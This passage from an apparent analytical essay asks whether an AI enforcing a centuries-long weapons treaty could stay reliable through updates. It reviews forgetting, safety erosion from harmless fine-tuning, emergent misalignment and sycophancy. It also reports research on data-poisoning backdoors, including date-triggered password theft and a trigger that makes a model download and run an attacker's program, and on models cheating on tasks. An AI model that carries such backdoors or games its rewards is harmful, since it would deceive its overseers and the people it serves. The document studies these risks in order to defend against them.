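Extending these rates of decay into the future would be a mistake. CL-Malware lost 31 points of accuracy in four years. At that rate, it would fall to 50 per cent about eighteen months later, and a straight-line projection would give no meaningful estimate for the remaining 290 years of a treaty. The decline might level off once the detector's outdated clues have stopped working and only the lasting ones remain, or it might come in jumps whenever the technology changes.

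The success of search on recent news is just as hard to extend to centuries of change. A 2026 article about a footballer's new club uses words and ideas from the model's training data, and only the name of the club is new. In the treaty's 250th year, a report on a suspicious laboratory might depend on a field of biology that grew out of another field, itself founded after the states froze the weights. The enforcer would have to read about both fields to understand the report, and keep enough of that reading in its context window to use it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that today's models already perform worse over long sessions. The tests on recent news do little to resolve Steven Byrnes's doubt that a model could hold centuries of unfamiliar science in its context window.

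Researchers could get closer to an answer by training a model only on texts from before 1900, giving it a modern library, and asking it which of several laboratories could produce a weapon. The model's training would then be missing more than a century of change relevant to the question. The test still wouldn't include smugglers, who in the treaty case would have had just as long to study the model.

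## Do ordinary updates change a model's values?

An enforcer can look up most new facts, but it may need its weights updated to recognize a faint pattern spread across thousands of shipping records. If training could add that pattern without changing anything else, much of the dilemma would go away, because the treaty's staff could update the enforcer every year and concentrate on keeping poisoned data out. Researchers can already test whether training is that selective when no attacker is involved.

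The tests can only measure behaviour. Most count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and a few use questions about power, oversight or how to treat people. A model can do worse on these tests without having acquired new goals, much as a customs officer can get careless without taking bribes. Carelessness alone would still be a serious problem in a model enforcing a weapons ban.

### Forgetting and its remedies

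Catastrophic forgetting happens because basic training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current material without checking whether this causes errors elsewhere. An update about desktop protein machines can therefore make the enforcer worse at dealing with fermenters, even though it was taught nothing false about them.

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the staff keep a sample of old examples and mix them into the new training data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version called dark experience replay (DER), which also stores the scores that the old network gave to each possible next word and trains the new network to reproduce them. The new network then has to match the old one's confidence as well as its answers.

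Another remedy is to merge models after training. A method called MagMax compares each trained version with the network they all started from and keeps the largest change to each weight. If safety training raised a weight by 0.05 and later biology training brought it back to 0.02 above its starting value, the merged network keeps the 0.05 increase. It may lose some biology knowledge as a result.

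Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, penalises changes to important weights during training. It minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

Here θ is all the weights, θᵢ is one of them, and θ*ᵢ is that weight's value at the end of the old training. *L*_new(θ) is the error on the new material. *F*ᵢ measures how much the network's answers on the old material change when weight *i* changes slightly, so it is large for weights that matter to old behaviour. Σ adds up the penalties over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts against the new. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights.

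Take a network with two weights, A and B, both at 0 after the old training. The new material would be best served if both were 1, so

*L*_new = ½(θ_A − 1)² + ½(θ_B − 1)².

Weight A matters a lot to old behaviour (*F*_A = 10) and B hardly at all (*F*_B = 0.1). The total is smallest when each weight equals 1 / (1 + λ*F*ᵢ), which gives:

| λ | Weight A | Weight B | Estimated harm to old behaviour | Error left on new material |
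|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |

Before the update, the error on the new material was 1. With λ at 1, the network learns what it can through B and barely changes A, as the method's designers intended. With λ at 100, old behaviour is almost fully preserved, but B can hardly move either, so the network learns very little. No setting of λ lets the network learn the part that needs A without harming the old behaviour. If the enforcer's grasp of the treaty and its grasp of protein chemistry both depend on A, the staff have to choose between them.

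### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also stop learning even when no penalty holds it back. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 pictures for training and 200 for testing. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a falling score meant the network had become a worse learner. The networks got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, or worse.

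The same thing happened in other settings. A larger network that learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, ended up 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated ant, which had to adapt its walk whenever the floor got more or less slippery, performed worse after each change. Even when the floor never changed, its performance collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps. Many units in these networks had gone dormant or come to duplicate each other.

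Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer and periodically resets the least useful unit. The reset gives the unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it doesn't disturb the rest of the network. In the 100-image experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and the networks kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. Simply penalising large weights also helped a good deal.

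This remedy might erase skills that an enforcer rarely uses. A unit that matters only when somebody ships a very rare toxin would contribute almost nothing in an average year, and the algorithm might reset it. Dohare and colleagues studied how well networks learn new tasks, so their results don't show whether rarely used old skills survive.

Language models seem to lose plasticity more slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time, and regularly tested how fast a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got slower at it, though the effect was fairly small. For a model with *P* weights (leaving out those that encode its vocabulary), they estimate that the decline begins after about

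*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

rounds of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. For one with a trillion weights it gives roughly 540 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion a year over the treaty's 300 years. That is a lot of reading for an annual update, so a very large enforcer might last the full term. But the largest model they tested had 314 million weights, and nobody should rely on a curve stretched that far.

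Loss of plasticity also depends on how abruptly tasks change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) point out that most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, whereas the world usually changes gradually. The word "sick", for example, gained its slang meaning of "cool" while keeping the old one. When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next, networks lost much less plasticity. The treaty's staff could do the same by mixing older records into each update, which replay also requires. Loss of plasticity therefore looks manageable for an enforcer and less worrying than forgetting.

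### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

A network can forget safe behaviour. Alssum and colleagues used 10,000 examples to teach LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests. Half of the examples were harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then trained the model on school maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks, none of which were harmful. After the maths training, it complied with 66 per cent of harmful requests.

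Some remedies for forgetting helped much more than others. The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Training method | After maths | After film reviews | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

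In the maths run, replay needed only 250 stored examples beside 5,000 lessons, and it lowered the model's maths score only from 24.8 to 22 per cent. EWC was worse both at limiting damage and at letting the model learn. It left most of the damage from maths training in place, and it cut the model's programming score from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent, much as a large λ would.

Replay can also make a model too strict. In a version of the test where a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary training. An enforcer with the same fault would delay many harmless activities that look dangerous, such as vaccine shipments.

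An enforcer would go through hundreds of updates, but Alssum and colleagues tested only one. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran four in a row, on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The training examples with the largest gradients, meaning those with the strongest effect on the weights, did the most harm to safety. Many of these called for a one-word answer where the model would normally write a paragraph, and training on them seemed to move the model back towards its state before safety training. Bach and colleagues therefore trained only on the fifth of the examples whose gradients were closest to the median. This method needs no stored safety examples, but it adds 51 per cent to the computation.

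Averaged over the four stages, ordinary training left Qwen2.5-7B complying with 36.7 per cent of harmful requests and LLaMA-3.1-8B with 44.2 per cent. Selecting examples reduced these figures to 10.2 and 18.3 per cent. EWC reduced Qwen's figure to 17.4 per cent but LLaMA's only to 40.2, and on a second set of harmful requests LLaMA did slightly worse with EWC than with ordinary training. The results varied widely from stage to stage, so small differences between methods mean little. Even with the best method, LLaMA complied with far more harmful requests than the original model, which had complied with about 3 per cent.

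This kind of selection would be awkward for an enforcer, because the examples that change its weights most may include those that contradict what it has learned, such as the first reports that weapons plants no longer buy growth medium. Discarding them would preserve its old behaviour partly by keeping it from learning new facts.

Refusals may be unusually easy to weaken. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, fell by 31 points. But the training barely changed how often either model turned down resources or influence that its task didn't require. The refusal figures are rough because they come from only 35 requests and a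 comparison that Kaplan hadn't planned. Still, the results suggest that an update can change some of a model's values while leaving others mostly intact.

### Narrow training, broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none on the same questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

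Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues infer that a model learns the apparent intent behind its training answers as well as their content. If an update has to include reports by inspectors who took bribes, the treaty's staff could label the reports as corrupt, which might keep the enforcer from learning to behave like the inspectors.

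Harmful material usually has to make up a substantial share of the training data to change a model's values. Kaplan replaced varying shares of the correct medical answers with subtly harmful ones and measured how much more often the models sought resources or influence they didn't need. With reasoning off, the Qwen model got 43 points worse when all the answers were harmful and 15 points worse when half were. When a quarter were harmful, the change was about 5 points, too small for the test to detect reliably. This suggests that a few bad documents that slip into a well-intentioned update are unlikely to corrupt a model's general outlook.

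Kaplan also found that such a change can be hard to see. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on answers of which three-quarters were harmful behaved almost exactly like the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points worse. A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the difference, and the reasoning itself looked about as acceptable as the answers. Anyone checking an updated enforcer should therefore test it both ways, particularly if busy offices might turn reasoning off to save money.

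Researchers still dispute why narrow lessons spread so far. One explanation is that the model has already learned something like a villain's persona from human writing, and that bad examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) supports this. It reports that misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero when researchers removed a small set of patterns from a network's internal activity throughout training.

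A month later, Li, Dai and colleagues argued against the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more malicious answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the misalignment by about half, although the content was the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before training helps predict where it will misbehave afterwards. In November, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still described the question as open.

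If Li and colleagues are right, the staff could predict which of the enforcer's judgments an update puts most at risk, and test those most thoroughly. But it would also mean that a bad lesson about shipping records would mostly damage the enforcer's ability to judge shipments, which is its main job.

Flawed rewards can have the same effect as flawed examples. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its programming tasks and then behaved badly on six unrelated tests, including one for sabotage. Further safety training on ordinary chats made the model look well behaved in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Cursor's Composer, a commercial product, also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands to escape a penalty, though Cursor reported no wider change in its behaviour. The chat result also suggests a risk with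 replay, since rehearsing one kind of case may leave other kinds unprotected.

### When approval becomes the lesson

User preferences have already changed the character of a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged some plainly bad decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

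That May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

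This was a new release, not live learning. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But the users who pressed the thumbs-up button were each rating one pleasant answer, and none was trying to corrupt the model. This episode is the closest real case to the hypothetical treaty states whose ratings gradually teach the enforcer to order fewer inspections.

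Users found the flattery ridiculous and posted examples, so OpenAI heard about the problem almost at once. The treaty's staff couldn't count on complaints from states that were getting too few inspections.

A reward can change traits it wasn't meant to change. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. The change was harmless, but few testers would have thought to check for it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares a model learning on the job to people whose pay depends on billable hours, who can become less honest about how they spend their time.

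### Can knowledge and values be kept apart?

Some evidence suggests that safe behaviour depends on a small part of a network. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing about 3 per cent of a model's weights, carefully chosen, destroyed its safety behaviour. Removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact. Staff might therefore try to find those weights, freeze them and train the rest.

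Springer and colleagues argue that this fails because training follows a curved path. The first steps of a biology lesson may avoid the sensitive directions completely. But each step changes which way the next one goes, and the path can bend into those directions later. Under their assumptions, the distance it travels there grows at least with the square of the training time *t*, and the harm grows with the square of that distance, so early in training

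harm ∝ *t*⁴, at least.

Doubling the amount of training then multiplies the harm by sixteen. The proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly tuned for safe behaviour and that the new task bends the path in this way, which some tasks may not do. If the theory holds for an enforcer, many short updates, each followed by safety training to repair the damage, should do much less harm than a few long ones.

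*When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) reports that harmless training leaves a model's internal representation of danger in place but disrupts the link between it and the decision to refuse. An enforcer damaged this way would still detect that an order for a toxin was suspicious, and would approve it anyway. That would be dangerous, but probably easier to repair than a loss of the ability to detect suspicious orders.

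The staff could also limit how far each update moves the enforcer's behaviour from that of the reference copy. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) sets a fixed limit on this distance and looks for the direction of change that teaches the model the most within that limit. By contrast, training an already capable model on plain questions and answers steadily increased its distance from the reference and made its reasoning worse.

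The July experiment, in which removing the persona patterns left no misaligned answers, is the strongest evidence that a lesson can be separated from its side effects. But Li and colleagues found that such patterns don't always carry over from one case to another. They identified a direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and when they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. The staff would need to know what kind of harm a lesson might do before they could block that harm.

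In present networks, then, knowledge and values are entangled but can be partly separated. Replay can easily preserve a particular behaviour through an update if someone has stored examples of it and nobody is deliberately causing the forgetting. The drafters of a treaty could store thousands of cases about fermenters and cultures but none about programmable tissue, which didn't exist yet. The enforcer's judgment about programmable tissue would depend on how two centuries of other training had changed it.

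## How many poisoned examples does it take to corrupt a large model?

A smuggler who wants to corrupt the enforcer has to get false documents into an update of mostly honest ones. Until recently, researchers usually measured such attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controlled, such as 0.1 per cent. If an attack's success depends on that share, the growth of science protects the enforcer, since hardly any smuggler could write one in every thousand papers in a literature of millions.

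### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the poisoned share of the training data matters much less than people had assumed. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text for their size. The team put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 training runs in total.

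Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger, an invented tag, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the trigger's effect by how much it raised the perplexity of the model's own writing, where a rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

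A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the poison came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

or about 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion it read. In the smallest model's ordinary training data, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless three invented Latin-sounding words followed them. Increasing the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A formula that fits these results is

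success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β),

where *n* is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker who wants to succeed 80 per cent of the time needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit too. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 examples to pass 80 per cent, again almost regardless of how much clean data surrounded them.

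Suppose the enforcer's annual update contains 40,000 scientific papers, and a century later it contains 4 million. If poisoning took 1 per cent of the papers, the attacker would have to write 400 for the first update and 40,000 for the later one. If it takes 250 papers regardless of the update's size, the attacker's work stays the same, while the staff have to search a hundred times as many papers.

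Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why extra clean data doesn't dilute the poison as one would expect. The attacker probably also benefits because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

Dilution does work against an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly

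Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They prove that in simple, smooth models *a* would normally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments *a* wasn't a whole number, which they attribute to rare examples carrying much of what a model learns. But with any positive *a*, more clean data means less damage. An opponent who hoped to make the enforcer generally erratic would therefore have to keep up with the growth of honest text, and a smuggler with a backdoor would not.

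### Where the constant number stops being 250

Writing gibberish is about as simple a behaviour as a model can learn, and an attack on the enforcer would probably need a harder one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to carry out software tasks. They also taught it to send the user's passwords to an attacker, without mentioning this in its reply, whenever the date in its instructions fell in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and honest examples separately across 161 training runs.

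Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but more of them were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance played a large part close to that threshold, where four runs on the same mixture of data had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

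A backdoor triggered by a date is alarming in an AI that enforces a 300-year treaty, because it could stay inactive until 2200. The staff could look for it by giving the enforcer false dates, but only if they thought to do so. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91 per cent. A filter that looks for strange words would miss a shipping record that triggers the backdoor by its number of pages.

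The 250-document result has two other limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have, and nobody has published a similar test at their scale. The backdoors also faded slowly when Souly and colleagues went on training poisoned models on clean text, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one fine-tuning experiment, 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero.

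Targeted training weakened the backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell below 30 per cent. However, those examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. The treaty's staff wouldn't know which behaviour to correct, whether the enforcer's German or its handling of vaccine shipments. The backdoor would also have little time to fade if an attacker could renew the poison at each update.

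### A backdoor that survived later training

Before a company offers a model to users, it normally trains the model further, in several stages, on carefully chosen data. In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether this training removes the effects of poisoned data from the public web in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that operate a computer by typing commands.

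Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads a program from the attacker's website and runs it, so the attacker could change what the program did long after the model's training ended. All later training used clean data. The models learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for completing tasks.

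One trigger was a rare string of dots, which an attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on the company's own machines without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues let the model try each request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once.

| Weights | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
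|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are the success rates after all the later training. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path backdoor's success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first clean stage, so the other two stages did not weaken it. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but an enforcer handles thousands of requests, and a smuggler may need only one approval.

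Ordinary tests would not reveal the poisoning to a tester who didn't know the trigger. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on the researchers' own tasks with the trigger removed. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, while an unpoisoned one averaged 58.3 per cent.

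This experiment can't test the constant-number finding, because all three models read the same amount of text at the same poison rate, and so the same number of poisoned documents, roughly 500,000. The results therefore don't show whether the number or the share mattered. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the text, the attack with the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests in the 4-billion model, compared with 20 per cent at the full rate in the same series. These figures are rough, because they come from single runs and a higher dose succeeded even less often. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times what the gibberish attack needed, and the effect was far weaker. An attacker who wants a useful action to survive later training should expect to write at least thousands of documents.

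Larger models were easier to corrupt. The trend covers only three small models, but it counts against the hope that a more capable enforcer would recognize poisoned examples and resist them.

### Can outsiders reach the training data?

All of these researchers put the poison into the data themselves. A real attacker has to get it there from outside.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison training data. Many large image collections were lists of web addresses from which each developer downloaded the pictures. If a website's domain name expired, anybody could buy it and put up different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two collections with hundreds of millions of images. The second method used Wikipedia, which copied its articles for download in a predictable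 order. An attacker could alter a page just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the change even after volunteers undid it, which they usually do within minutes. The researchers knew of no real attack of either kind, and six of the ten collections they studied have since added checks for altered files. Older collections had more expired addresses, which suggests a greater risk for an enforcer that may rely on sources a century old.

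A more recent study looked at comments under web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that 3.4 per cent of pages have comments, that 71.9 per cent of planted comments would survive when software extracts a page's text, and that 5.5 per cent of those would get through the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

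0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try posting comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting software. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and they tested only one set of filters, so stricter filters might let through far fewer. Advertisements did not work because their text never reached the training data.

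Some governments already seem to be writing for AI systems. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project had warned a month earlier that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

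Researchers disagree about whether this has any effect on training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the articles end up in training data. But NewsGuard, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), described the target as "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot finds when it searches the web. Alyukov (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of manipulation in a small test. According to the paper, chatbots cite such sites mainly when few other sources cover the subject, a gap known as a data void.

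Later results fit this explanation fairly well. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Two chatbots repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of the relevant answers. A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), found that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified false claims, while 52 per cent rebutted them.

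None of this shows that any model's weights have changed. It does suggest that an enforcer would be weakest on subjects with few sources, whether it updated its weights on those sources or only read them. For example, perhaps only one company has ever published anything about its new laboratory, while thousands of people write about a war.

The evidence of intent is clearer. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. The agency planned imitation encyclopedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the encyclopedias went online before the hosting company blocked them.

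The best evidence that state-controlled text reaches a model's weights comes from China, where this probably happened without anyone planning it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for passages that matched news the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents about some political leaders and institutions, the share was close to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

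Waight and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on more of this material. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, so their training data probably included those phrases.

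A government's share can be even larger in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web data.

### Is a backdoor a change of values?

A model that writes gibberish after a strange tag hasn't acquired new goals. Pallakonda and colleagues found that alignment tests did not distinguish their password-stealing models from clean ones. An enforcer with this kind of backdoor would fail to uphold the treaty only in the smuggler's case.

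The exception could be quite wide, however. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned examples, because the models had learned the general pattern. If the pattern were a company's name, the enforcer might stop applying the treaty to that company and approve everything it ever shipped, even though its attitude to biological weapons had not changed.

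Hu and colleagues note that they planted only one fixed command, and that nobody knows whether a more flexible behaviour would be as persistent. If it is less persistent, this would protect a programmer from an AI assistant that adds a different hidden flaw to each project. It would protect an enforcer less, because many of its most important decisions come down to a fixed answer, such as "approved".

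How the poison is written also matters. Some of the documents showed a model responding to the trigger, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. With the file-path trigger, the statements produced the 4-billion-parameter model's 92.7 per cent success rate, while the demonstrations produced only 3.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that the statements may have taught the model a false belief that nothing in later training contradicted. In the treaty case, an attacker could publish technical notes that mention in passing that cargo with a certain code is exempt. The enforcer would then let weapons through while trying to apply the treaty faithfully.

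Changing a model's general outlook seems to take much more poison, as Kaplan's experiments on medical advice suggested. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger. When 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured that company 71.5 per cent of the time, up from 52.5 per cent. After ordinary chat training, less than 3 points of that 19-point increase remained. Larger models lost more of the planted preference, whereas larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiment kept more of the backdoor. Perhaps this is because chat training often compares products but almost never includes a secret trigger.

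So a smuggler with a few thousand documents has a fair chance of planting an exception but little chance of changing the enforcer's values. A state that regrets signing the treaty could do more, because it can produce text on the scale that Waight and colleagues found. It could have its universities and newspapers openly describe its toxin programme as vaccine research for thirty years.

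## What happens when an attacker can poison update after update?

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents into a single training run. With yearly updates, each new attempt builds on the results of the last, so a change too small to notice in year 40 is part of the baseline in year 41. Whether such changes add up over centuries depends mostly on how the unpoisoned data change the enforcer in the meantime.

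### A toy model

A very simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how this works. Suppose the enforcer keeps one number, *c*, for the amount of growth medium that a laboratory normally orders. Each month it receives a report of one order, of size *x*. If *x* is within a margin *r* of *c*, the enforcer accepts the order and adjusts its idea of normal:

*c* ← *c* + α(*x* − *c*).

If *x* is more than *r* away from *c*, the enforcer sends an inspector and leaves *c* unchanged. Otherwise, *c* moves a fraction α of the way to *x*, where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With *c* at 10 tonnes and α at 0.1, an order of 10.5 tonnes raises *c* to 10.05.

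Honest orders change over the years. If they grow by *v* each month, *c* trails behind them, and the gap widens until each report moves *c* by exactly *v*. That happens when α times the gap equals *v*, so

lag = *v* / α.

Now suppose a smuggler supplies every report. The smuggler's best move is to order as much as the enforcer will accept, which is *c* + *r*. Each such order raises *c* by

speed = α*r*,

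and next month the smuggler can order a little more. No order ever looks suspicious in the month when it arrives.

Multiplying the lag by the speed gives *rv*, because α cancels out. Slowing the learner so that an attacker can move it only half as fast therefore doubles its lag behind honest change. The table uses a margin of one tonne and honest growth of 0.001 tonnes (one kilogram) a month.

| Learning rate α | Lag behind honest orders | How far the smuggler moves *c* each month | Time to move *c* by one tonne |
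|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 kg | 100 kg | 10 months |
| 0.01 | 100 kg | 10 kg | 8 years |
| 0.001 | 1,000 kg | 1 kg | 83 years |

The setting in the last row is risky, although it looks the safest, because its lag is as large as the margin. Honest orders would be at the limit of what the enforcer accepts. Since it learns nothing from orders it rejects, one unusually busy year could leave it permanently behind.

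For *c* to follow honest change, α*r* has to be larger than *v*. But α*r* is also the speed at which the smuggler can move *c*. A smuggler who controls the reports can therefore move any system of this kind at least as fast as honest change does.

The enforcer's one other option is to narrow the margin. Halving *r* halves the product, which makes the enforcer safer for the same lag. A narrower margin also causes more false alarms, because honest orders vary from month to month, and somebody has to carry out the extra inspections.

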